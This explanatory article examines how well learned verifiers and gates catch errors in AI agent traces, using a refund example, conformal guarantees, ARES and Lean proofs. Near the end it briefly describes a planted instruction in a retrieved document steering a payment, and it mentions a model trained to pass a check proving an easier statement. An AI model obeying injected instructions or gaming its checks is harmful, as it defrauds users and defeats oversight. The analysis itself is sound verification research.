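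The result was far worse on DROP, a dataset of reading questions that require operations such as counting or subtracting. Lynx-8B caught only 3.0% of DROP errors at the 1% limit. With that recall, 97 of the shop's 100 faulty traces would pass, and 9.8% of passing traces would be wrong, compared with 10% without a gate. The default threshold was a poor alternative, because it flagged 45.0% of the sound answers on DROP. The miscount in the refund trace is closer to a DROP question than to the simpler fact-matching in some of the other datasets.

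These figures come from checking answers against documents, so they may not hold for agent traces. They also somewhat overstate how well a live gate would perform, because the 1% results use a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen using that dataset's own labels. A live gate needs a threshold set in advance.

### Why reasoning makes the scores extreme

Recall falls so steeply because, under a strict limit on false alarms, the few sound traces with the highest error scores determine the threshold. To block no more than nine of 900 sound traces, the threshold has to be at least as high as the tenth-highest error score among them. If the detector gives 50 sound traces error scores near 1, the threshold must also be near 1, and most of the faulty traces score no higher, so they get through.

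Detectors that reason first often produce scores close to 0 or 1. On safety classification, the other task in the study, a fine-tuned Llama model scored most texts below 0.1 or above 0.9 when it reasoned first, including many it got wrong. When it answered directly, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong scores were less extreme.

Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the probability of each verdict, to see how the confidence builds up. One harmless request was for a 60-second video script about making money with AI tools. The probability of "unsafe" started at 9% and dropped to almost zero while the model restated the request, then climbed to 99% as the model speculated about vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily towards 100%. Some of that rise is expected, because a false alarm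 is by definition a case that ended above 50%, but this doesn't explain why the probabilities finished so close to 100%.

Reasoning still improves accuracy, because it fixes more wrong verdicts than it introduces. An untuned Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 new ones. But the remaining false alarms tend to have extreme scores, so moving the threshold does little to remove them.

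### Switching the reasoning off, or using both

Without reasoning, Lynx-8B was less accurate overall (71.9%), but it caught 46.5% of errors when false alarms were limited to 1%, compared with 35.4% with reasoning. The two modes were almost level at a 3% limit, and the reasoning mode was slightly ahead at 5%. A company that chose the mode with higher overall accuracy would therefore get the worse one for a gate that must rarely raise false alarms.

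Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better than using either alone. The 2026 version of *Reasoning's Razor* tests QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, without fine-tuning. At the 1% limit, the model caught 39.2% of errors with reasoning, 51.8% without it, and 58.0% with the averaged scores. The table applies these recalls to 1,000 traces, 100 of them faulty.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Recall | Faulty traces passed | Sound traces blocked | Share of passing traces that are wrong |
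|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B, reasoning, default threshold | 17.3% | 82.9% | 17 | 156 | 2.2% |
| Lynx-8B, reasoning | 1% | 35.4% | 65 | 9 | 6.8% |
| Lynx-8B, reasoning, DROP only | 1% | 3.0% | 97 | 9 | 9.8% |
| Lynx-8B, no reasoning | 1% | 46.5% | 54 | 9 | 5.7% |
| QwQ-32B, both modes averaged | 1% | 58.0% | 42 | 9 | 4.5% |

All of these gates remove a larger share of bad traces than of good ones, which is enough for screening. None comes close to letting through only one bad trace per thousand accepted, which would require catching about 99.1% of bad traces at a 1% false alarm rate.

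Neither remedy helped much on DROP. Without reasoning, Lynx-8B caught 4.0% of the errors there, and its accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on DROP from 54.7% to 80.4%, but at the 1% false-alarm limit the model caught 6.4% of errors with reasoning, 7.0% without and 7.2% with the average. It reached 47.6% only when the team allowed 15% false alarms. Newer models should do better on such questions, but higher accuracy doesn't guarantee good recall at the 1% limit.

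Recall also depends on how the score is produced. Some developers ask a judge to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. On safety texts, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave an average recall of 15.5% at the 1% limit with reasoning and 10.0% without. On several datasets the recall was zero. Using the probabilities of its verdict words instead gave an average of 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. A model that states only a few different numbers gives many texts the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

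Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain helped the reasoning mode. On one set of chatbot conversations, it raised QwQ-32B's recall from 21.5% to 40.1%. Answering directly still gave better results overall.

### Twenty checks in a row

False alarms add up when a gate checks every step, as they do with a gate on the lowest step score. If each of 20 checks wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, independently of the others, the gate blocks $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, of sound traces (164 of 900). False alarms within one trace probably aren't independent, since an odd writing style could trigger several at once. That would lower the share of sound traces blocked, to as little as 1% if the same traces fail every check.

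The extra blocking does not necessarily make the gate safer. Suppose each faulty trace has one bad step, and the step checker catches it 35.4% of the time, which was Lynx-8B's recall on whole answers. The checks on the other 19 steps also raise false alarms in faulty traces, so the gate blocks 47% of those traces. But it also blocks sound traces at almost the same extra rate, and 6.8% of passing traces are still wrong, the same as with a single check. Checking by step helps only if it makes the bad step easier to catch. It did in REVEAL, where step-by-step verdicts were considerably better than one verdict on the whole trace.

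To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, each of the 20 checks would need a rate of about 0.05%. Few studies report recall at rates this low. At 0.1%, the fine-tuned safety classifier in *Reasoning's Razor* caught 3.7% of unsafe texts with reasoning turned on and 19.8% with it off.

According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, repeated checks can also make standard methods fail badly when a step checker guides generation, because checker errors that seem harmless on their own can compound.

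### Retrying until something passes

Retrying after a block often recovers a good answer with little extra work on easy requests, but on hard ones most of the accepted answers can be wrong. For example, if an agent gets a request wrong 95% of the time, then at Lynx-8B's default rates each attempt has a 16% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes and a 4% chance of producing a right one that passes. If the attempts are independent and the agent retries until something passes, about 80% of the accepted answers are wrong. At the 1% false alarm limit, 93% would be wrong.

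More attempts can't improve that proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer. In the notation used here, let $s = p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)$ be the chance that a single attempt passes. After up to $N$ attempts, the chance of having accepted a correct answer is

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on $N$. The second is the chance that any answer has passed by then, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. For the hard request, the first factor is 0.20, so the chance of accepting a right answer cannot exceed 20%, however many attempts the shop runs. The chance of accepting a wrong one rises from 16% towards 80% as $N$ grows.

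This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the agent gave the same wrong answer whenever it was wrong, and the detector always gave that answer the same verdict, most wrong answers would stay blocked through every retry. With unlimited attempts, about 19% of accepted answers would be wrong, but the agent would need around 20 attempts on average to produce a right answer. Real agents probably fall somewhere between full independence and this exact repetition.

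A real service also has a mixture of requests, and retries shift that mixture. Take 900 easy requests that the agent gets wrong 2% of the time, and 100 hard ones that it gets wrong 95% of the time. With independent attempts and Lynx-8B's default rates, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Requests with an accepted answer | Wrong answers accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 753 | 19 | 2.6% |
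| 3 | 944 | 43 | 4.6% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 83 | 8.3% |

With no gate, 11.3% of answers would be wrong, so unlimited retries undo most of the gate's benefit. Easy requests pass early, so most later attempts are on hard ones.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted a model's program if it passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. As models made more attempts, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

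Their simple model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why programs that pass after more attempts are more likely to be wrong. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. A program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. A rejection is therefore also evidence that the task is hard, and a team could use it to send the request to a person sooner.

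How many attempts to allow depends on how much harm an accepted wrong answer does. With these figures, a second attempt is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. Stroebl and colleagues measured the best limit for four models. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four, even with computing counted as free. In their theoretical model, when the harm was ten times the benefit, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model, meaning that nobody should use those models for the task.

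### Why more judges may not help

Another response is to keep the answer and use more judges. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges on mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%.

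On a set of hard science questions, the same procedure cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The share of correct final answers rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts and 4.8 points with 64. Voting removes mistakes that the judges make at random but reinforces those that most of them share. A company can tell which kind of mistake its judges make only by comparing several judges' decisions on the same wrong traces.

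### Setting the threshold by cost

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many sound traces are worth blocking to stop one more faulty one. If a missed error costs $C_m$ and blocking a sound trace costs $C_b$, the average cost per trace is

$$p(1-r)\,C_m + (1-p)\,f\,C_b.$$

The next table applies this to Lynx-8B with reasoning, again for 1,000 traces, 100 of them faulty. Each blocked sound trace counts as 1, and each missed error counts as either 2 or 10.

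| Setting | Faulty traces passed | Sound traces blocked | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1% false alarms | 65 | 9 | 138 | 655 |
| 3% false alarms | 47 | 27 | 121 | 497 |
| 5% false alarms | 39 | 45 | 124 | 440 |
| 15% false alarms | 22 | 135 | 179 | 357 |
| Default threshold (17.3%) | 17 | 156 | 190 | 327 |

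If a miss is twice as bad as a needless block, the 3% setting does the least total harm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the default threshold does the least harm of the settings compared, though one that blocks even more might be better. A 1% limit would then do twice as much harm as the default. Chegini and colleagues have good reasons for wanting few false alarms in a chatbot, but those reasons don't necessarily apply to a gate on payments.

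The harm done by a needless block depends on what happens next. If a blocked refund goes to an employee who needs three minutes to approve it, the harm is small and the shop can tolerate many such blocks. If the agent refuses the refund outright, the shop may lose a customer. Missed errors also vary in how much harm they do, so a shop might reasonably set a stricter threshold for a €2,000 television than for a kettle.

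The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Iyengar studied software agents whose patches had to pass a language-model checker, and measured success as the share of issues fixed. With one attempt, a fixed threshold of 0.5 cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good patches and the agent could not try again. Success was highest with no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more. This measure treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. Where a wrong result is much worse than none, as for a shop that would much rather make no payment than a wrong one, the user should still check a single attempt.

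To plan for other thresholds, a company needs to know the recall at several false alarm rates. The AUC doesn't provide these figures. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of retrying, or of picking the best-scoring answer, depends on the shape of the whole curve of recall against false alarms. It also finds that one can't predict results with many attempts from results with a few.

### When to set it again

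The best threshold depends on the agent's error rate, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose an update cuts the share of faulty traces from 10% to 1%, while recall and false alarm rates stay the same and a miss still counts ten times as much as a block. Weighted errors at the default threshold now total 188 per 1,000 traces, compared with 100 with no gate. The 1% setting now has the lowest total, at about 75.

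The rates usually change too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, as the refund agent does after its miscount.

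Upgrading an agent can therefore make the traces that pass the gate less reliable. Suppose the agent's error rate halves from 10% to 5%, but the share of wrong traces the gate catches falls from 68% to 17%. If the gate blocks an assumed 5% of good traces in both cases, the share of passing traces that are wrong rises from 3.6% to 4.4%.

Resetting the threshold may solve part of this problem for checkers that give a score. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a small and a large Llama model, using 19 reward models as checkers. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often with only 9 of the 19, no more than chance would predict. A fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust,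 so the tests themselves would have to be better.

A change of subject can matter just as much. At its default threshold, Lynx-8B wrongly flagged 4.2% of sound answers about COVID-19, 36.2% of those about financial reports and 45.0% of those on DROP. False alarms also increase with harder requests. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they reject correct work because their own solution is wrong. A shop that starts sending its agent more complicated claims may have more of the agent's work blocked, even if the agent handles those claims well.

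After resetting a threshold, the shop should measure the resulting rates on traces it didn't use to choose that threshold. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) does this with reward models, setting each threshold on one group of problems and measuring false acceptances on another. Checking a strict limit takes many labeled traces. If a gate flags 5 of 500 sound traces, the measured false alarm rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. Recall is harder to estimate, because an agent with a 10% error rate produces only about 50 faulty traces in every 500.

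## Can a score of this kind carry a guarantee?

A score of this kind can carry a guarantee even if the metric behind it is poor. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a filter that deletes doubtful claims from a model's answers so that a chosen share of the answers, such as 80%, contain no false claims. The guarantee holds for any way of scoring the claims, even random numbers, but a bad scorer makes the filter delete more claims. Only about a quarter of the short biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims.

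The strongest argument for certification is that a set of labelled examples can turn scores into a threshold with a known error rate, even if the metric is inaccurate and the model's internals are inaccessible. A score of 0.93 means little without such a threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 answers per dataset. Other researchers use different theorems to claim stronger guarantees. You et al. describe the step scores from their method, ARES, as certified. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, a learned checker can be used to build a system that never returns an incorrect trace. In mathematics, the program Lean can check a whole proof without a learned score.

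The theorems are valid, but they bound different quantities, and it is easy to read more into them than they prove.

### How ARES scores a chain of steps

You et al. designed ARES for errors like step 4 of the refund trace, which a checker will accept if it takes the miscount in step 3 as a premise. But a checker that ignored all the earlier steps would reject conclusions that depend on them. ARES instead uses each earlier step as a premise only some of the time, and how often depends on how well supported the step is.

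The method separates base claims, the information the model was given, from derived claims, the steps it wrote. Each base claim has a preset probability of being sound. In each run, the program includes each base claim in the premises with that probability. It then uses an entailment model to estimate the probability of the first derived claim given those premises. If the estimate is 0.7, the program adds the claim to the premises with probability 0.7. It repeats this for each remaining derived claim in order, using the premises included so far. After $N$ runs, a derived claim's score is the average of its $N$ estimated probabilities.

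In the refund trace, the base claims are the two recorded dates and the 30-day policy. We assume the program always includes them. Steps 1 and 2 only repeat the record, so the derived claims are steps 3, 4 and 5. The entailment model in these experiments is usually a prompted language model that picks one of seven labels. Among these labels, "very likely" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0.5, "unlikely" as 0.2 and "very unlikely" as 0.

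Suppose the entailment model labels the miscount in step 3, "That is 28 days", as unlikely. Step 3 then scores 0.2, and the program keeps it in about one run in five. In those runs, the model labels step 4 as very likely. In the others, the premises include only the dates and the policy, and the model labels step 4 as unlikely. Step 4 therefore scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If step 5 is very likely when step 4 is among the premises and very unlikely when it isn't, step 5 also scores 0.36. The table compares these scores with the results when the entailment model makes the same counting mistake as the agent.

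| Step | Entailment model suspects the miscount | Entailment model makes the same miscount |
|---|---|---|
| 3. That is 28 days | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 4. So the request qualifies | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 5. Issue the refund | 0.36 | 1.00 |

In the first case, ARES gives low scores to the original error and to both steps that depend on it, as intended.

Equation 4 in the ARES paper, which gives the probability of a particular selection of base claims, has a misprint. The factor for each claim should be $p_i^{\alpha_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\alpha_i}$, where $\alpha_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is included and 0 if it is left out. The paper prints the second exponent as $\alpha_i$. With $p_i = 0.95$, the printed version gives a weight of 0.0475 to including the claim and 1 to leaving it out, instead of 0.95 and 0.05. The paper's step-by-step algorithm draws the claims correctly.

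### What the ARES theorem bounds

The guarantee concerns the number of runs. For a trace with $m$ derived claims, You and colleagues prove that if

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every claim's estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true score. The proof is short. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $N$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. With $m$ claims, the chance that at least one average misses is at most $m$ times as large. Setting $2me^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the bound.

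For ten steps, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is log(400) ÷ 0.02, or about 300 runs. Each run calls the entailment model once per step, so the trace needs about 3,000 calls. Many of these calls repeat the same question with the same premises, so a program can store the answers and reuse them. In the experiments, this reduced the number of calls to between 3% and 31% of the theoretical figure. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the number of runs to about 30,000.

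The "true score" in this theorem is the average that ARES would reach after infinitely many runs with the same entailment model, not the probability that the step is correct. In the right-hand column of the table, every run gives the same result, so the sampling error is zero and the theorem holds, but the refund is wrong.

A trace this short doesn't need sampling. With the base claims always included, only seven different questions are possible: one about step 3, two about step 4 and four about step 5. Asking all seven would give the exact scores, but the shop would learn nothing more about whether 28 is the right number.

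The paper's results suggest that sampling error is a fairly small part of the problem. Cutting the number of runs for a ten-step trace from 265 to 17 lowered macro-F1 only from 0.640 to 0.595 on the mathematics benchmark PRMBench, and from 0.708 to 0.687 on DeltaBench. Most of the mistakes occurred with either number of runs. The paper acknowledges that ARES depends on the quality of its entailment model, assumes that the base claims are accurate, and may create false confidence when it consistently misses some type of error. ARES may still be a better screen than a checker that treats every earlier step as true. But learning how often a step with a score of 0.9 is right requires comparing scores with correct labels.

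### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for making that comparison. Mohri and Hashimoto begin with answers that people have already labelled. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring method rates each claim. Their best scoring method had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported the claim. For each labelled answer, they then record the highest score among its false claims. Keeping only the claims that score higher would remove every false claim from that answer.

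Suppose a team labels nine traces and records the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.83. The team will accept false claims remaining in 20% of filtered traces, so it sets the threshold at the eighth score, 0.71, and removes every claim that scores no higher than that. The highest-scoring false claim in the next trace is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, its score is no higher than 0.71, so the filter removes all the false claims in the trace.

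With $n$ labelled examples and a permitted error rate $\eta$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\eta) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. The chance that the next filtered output contains no false claim is then at least $1-\eta$. Under mild conditions it is also at most $1-\eta+\frac{1}{n+1}$, so the filter isn't much stricter than necessary.

The argument about the ten places requires the traces to be exchangeable, which means shuffling their order would not change any of the probabilities. A random sample of this month's requests is exchangeable with another random request from the same month, but may not be with next year's requests or those from a new agent.

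The method also needs $\eta$ to be at least $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in a thousand requires at least 999 labelled traces. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score that any false claim received in the sample. One very convincing false claim, or one true claim mislabelled as false, would then set the threshold for every future request.

An entailment model can supply the scores. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* compares a small entailment model that reads the whole source document with prompted language models that rate their confidence in each claim. On biographies, the entailment model did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computing. But at strict error rates, the filter discarded a large share of the true claims with every scorer.

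### When one claim depends on another

A filter that judges claims separately can remove a step that a later claim depends on. It might delete "That is 28 days" from the refund trace and keep "28 is under 30, so the request qualifies". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each remaining claim to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), which builds on their method, gives an example from the proof that √2 is irrational. The claim that $p^2$ is even is valid only if the filter also keeps the earlier claim that $p^2 = 2q^2$.

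In this version, GPT-4o first draws a graph of which claims rely on which others. The filter removes a claim if it looks too risky or if anything it relies on has been removed. Removing step 3 of the refund trace would therefore also remove steps 4 and 5. Calibration works much as before, except that people label whole sets of remaining claims instead of single claims. On school competition mathematics, the method reached 90% correctness while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% correctness while keeping nearly 90% of them.

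The guaranteed minimum holds even if GPT-4o draws a bad graph, as long as people label the remaining sets directly. But a bad graph can make the filter remove too much or leave the results hard to follow, and GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long outputs. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which extends the approach to scientific text, points out that a perfect graph would make calibration unnecessary, because one could keep everything that follows from the truth.

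An output can satisfy this guarantee without answering the question. At the 10% error setting, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. In the refund example, the filtered trace might contain two accurate dates but no decision.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also asked the model to fill in the gaps in the filtered outputs. At the 5% setting, this lowered the model's error rate from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% when the filter had treated claims separately. A shop could use the same method to have its agent recount the days. But the guarantee covers only what the filter kept, so the new steps would need their own check.

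### What a 5% error rate can hide

Suppose the shop sets the error rate at 5% and pays a refund only if "issue the refund" survives the filter. Out of 1,000 requests, it should expect at most about 50 filtered traces to contain a false claim. If the filter removes the payment step from 600 traces, the shop pays the other 400. All 50 bad traces could be among those 400, which would make 12.5% of the payments unsound. Empty outputs count as correct, so a filter can easily meet the 5% target by deleting nearly everything. The shop needs the error rate among non-empty outputs, which *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* recommends also reporting.

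The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all kinds of request. Suppose 900 ordinary requests have a 4% error rate and 100 requests for exchanged items have a 64% error rate. That makes 36 + 64 = 100 errors in 1,000, which satisfies a 10% guarantee even though the system gets most requests for exchanged items wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto mention this limitation and suggest later conformal methods that address it. A simple remedy is to calibrate each kind of request separately, though each then needs its own labelled examples.

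A small set of labelled examples can also be unrepresentative by chance. Mohri and Hashimoto split their 50 answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result matched the target closely, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers at a time. Still, an organization that calibrates once and uses the same threshold for months depends on the one sample it drew.

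The guarantee also depends on what counts as "correct". Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Their theorem would also hold with labels from an automated fact checker, but it would then guarantee agreement with the fact checker. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined and likewise rely on the annotator's judgement, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a pupil.

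### When new requests don't match the labelled ones

The promised error rate may not hold when exchangeability fails. When *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* applied thresholds set on GPT-4's claims to those of a much smaller model, correctness could fall below the target, especially at strict settings and most clearly in mathematics. The entailment scorers that stayed accurate with one small model behaved differently with other models.

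In a harder test, the researchers replaced some of the true claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones, and correctness dropped sharply below the target. They then did the same to the labelled calibration examples. Correctness was still far too low when they replaced 25% of the test claims but only 10% of the calibration claims. Matching the two percentages restored correctness but left many more outputs empty. A company would rarely know the right percentage in advance, and the scorers couldn't distinguish the false claims from true ones well enough to preserve useful answers.

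A gate can itself cause this kind of mismatch. If the agent keeps trying until a trace passes, the accepted traces differ from the first attempts that the shop labelled. The shop can deal with that by labelling the final results of the same retry procedure. Training the agent on traces that passed changes the mix of traces again, so the old calibration gives no guarantee for the new agent.

### A checker with separate limits on two kinds of mistake

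Balcan and colleagues start from the fact that a checker changes what a generator writes. They distinguish soundness mistakes, where the checker accepts a wrong step, from completeness mistakes, where it rejects a correct one. A soundness mistake lets the generator build on an error, whereas a completeness mistake often requires only another attempt.

In the analysed system, a language model proposes a first step and a learned checker accepts or rejects it. The model retries a rejected step up to a set limit, and moves on once the checker accepts one. If it reaches the limit without an accepted step, the system answers "I don't know". Checking each step can greatly raise the chance of a correct solution. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right would get ten steps in a row right only about 0.1% of the time, but a good checker lets it retry each step until it succeeds or reaches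 the limit.

With high probability over the training process, the share of new problems that get an incorrect trace is no higher than a bound set by the checker's soundness mistakes. If the training method never makes a soundness mistake, that share is zero. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- Among the checkers that the training method can choose from, at least one agrees with the expert on every step.
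- During training, the expert labels traces that the model and the unfinished checker produce together, and marks the first wrong step in each.
- On most problems, the model has at least some minimum chance of writing a correct next step after any correct beginning. Several models can share this task if at least one of them can supply each step.
- New problems come from the same fixed distribution as the training problems.

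The first assumption is the hardest to defend for ordinary language. Nobody has shown that a PRM's weights can be set to match an expert on every refund, and two experts may disagree about what counts as delivery. The last assumption is that requests are similar, which conformal methods also require. But the theory does allow the traces to change in response to the checker, which is an advantage for a gate with retries.

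Requiring complete soundness can also greatly increase the number of mistakes a method makes while learning. With 1,000 candidate checkers, a method that follows the majority vote makes at most about 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. A method that must never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate does. Each needless rejection may eliminate only one candidate, so the method can make 999 mistakes in the worst case. This can happen when each candidate rejects a different single trace. Allowing one soundness mistake in that example reduces the total to one, because the first bad trace the method accepts identifies the right checker.

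A guarantee is much easier to get for some tasks. In river-crossing puzzles, where a farmer must ferry items without leaving the wrong ones together, a checker can start with a list of moves known to be legal and reject all others. Whenever an expert corrects a needless rejection, the checker adds that move to the list. It never accepts an illegal move, and the number of mistakes can't exceed the number of legal moves. A shop could similarly accept only the kinds of step that its staff have approved, if it can describe those kinds precisely enough.

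The kind of training data matters as much as the amount. Balcan and colleagues prove that training a checker on records of a model working with a perfect checker can leave many more soundness mistakes. A perfect checker never rejects a good step, so the records can't show how the model behaves after such a rejection. In their proof, a wrong rejection leads the model to propose a bad step that was not in the learned checker's training data. In the refund example, a checker might reject a correct count of 33 days, and the agent might then try an argument that nobody had labelled.

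### Formal proof and the problem of translation

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small core program checks every inference against fixed rules, so a proof with an invalid step fails, however fluent it is. There is no threshold to calibrate, and the check works the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. A model trained to pass the check can't get an invalid inference accepted unless the checker has a bug, but the model could still prove an easier statement than the one intended.

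OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 included both checked and unchecked work. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems and withdrew three within a day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It corrected another 14 in the same period (Actu Alt Plus, *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA*, 2026). OpenAI had warned that the degree of verification varied and that results without a formal version might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

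What the withdrawals imply about Lean depends on whether the three manuscripts came with complete Lean code for their proofs. If they didn't, a formal check would probably have caught the sign error. If they did, the code most likely proved something slightly different from the claim in the manuscript. The three withdrawals also don't give an error rate, because they include only mistakes that people noticed in the first day.

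The translation problem is that Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what was intended. A person also has to check that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption or an unfinished part, since Lean permits both if the author declares them.

A refund rule can easily go wrong this way. Counting from 1 January 2026, the delivery on 3 March is day 62 and the request on 5 April is day 95. The rule should check whether 95 − 62 is at most 30, and refuse this request because the gap is 33 days. Suppose a programmer reverses the subtraction and writes 62 − 95. Lean returns 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, so the formal rule computes a gap of 0 days. Lean will then correctly prove that this request qualifies under the formal rule, along with every other request made after delivery.

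Checking a short rule is much less work than checking a long proof, so formalization is still valuable when many decisions use the same rule. The shop can read its 30-day rule carefully once and test it on a few late requests. Free-form reasoning is harder to check this way because each new step needs its own translation. If a language model writes the translations and another model judges whether they match the original steps, the certainty of the proof again depends on a learned judgement about whether two texts mean the same thing.

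## Where do such metrics fit in an agent pipeline?

An entailment or coherence score is most useful in the middle of an agent's work, when the agent turns what it has read into statements. It helps less at the start, when the agent gathers evidence, and at the end, when it spends money or changes a record. Several designs from 2026 use ordinary code to control the final action and use a model only for questions that code can't answer.

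### From the order record to the payment

The refund agent first retrieves the order record, the refund policy and the customer's message. An entailment score uses these texts as its premise, so it can't reveal that one of them is false. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what agents do, that research on linking claims to sources usually takes the source as given. But an agent's source may be a note it saved to its own memory last week. A decision that follows from a false note about this customer's time limit would still score well, as would one that follows from an outdated policy.

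Missing documents cause the same problem. If the agent never looked up whether the shop had already refunded an order, every sentence in the trace can still agree with the evidence. A program can require that lookup before any payment.

Once the agent starts reasoning, the metric can also check steps 1 and 2 against the order record, or a remark about the customer's complaint against the complaint itself. Code is better for checking calculations, and *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to apply it to free-form reasoning. At intervals, a separate run of the same model reads the trace so far and extracts the variables that a checking program needs, which for a refund would be the two dates and the number of days. The main run continues in the meantime and has to wait only before a call that would change a record. On a telecom customer-service benchmark, this raised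 one model's task completion from 32% to 87%. The checking program can still give a wrong answer if an extracted variable, such as a date, is wrong.

When the agent calls the payment function with an order number, an amount and a card, a score can show whether the order number appears in the record, but not whether the agent has permission to pay or the card belongs to the customer. A fraudulent payment may even score well. If a retrieved document contains a planted instruction to send the money to a certain account, a payment to that account agrees with the document.

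Even a well-supported refund can do harm. If the payment service times out after sending the money and the agent tries again, the same evidence supports the second refund as well as it supported the first. Only a record of completed payments would show the duplicate.

### Free checks first, then a judge

Afoud and Wu run deterministic gates before any model judge, so only output that passes them reaches the judge. They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that need four linked lookups. Without the added checks, the model answered none of them. With gates and no separate planning stage, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The ten runs were two passes over the same five questions with identical results, so the eight correct answers cover only four questions.

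The gates rejected 24 outputs, and in eight cases the agent then produced a different answer that the system accepted. The judges rejected three outputs, one of which led to an accepted correction. In that case the agent had submitted a literal placeholder as its answer, and the researchers later wrote a three-line gate to catch it. They suggest using a judge heavily during development and writing a gate for each type of error it catches repeatedly.

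The gates' contribution is uncertain because the versions with gates also had loop controls, such as one that stops the agent from repeating an identical tool call. These controls may explain much of the improvement.

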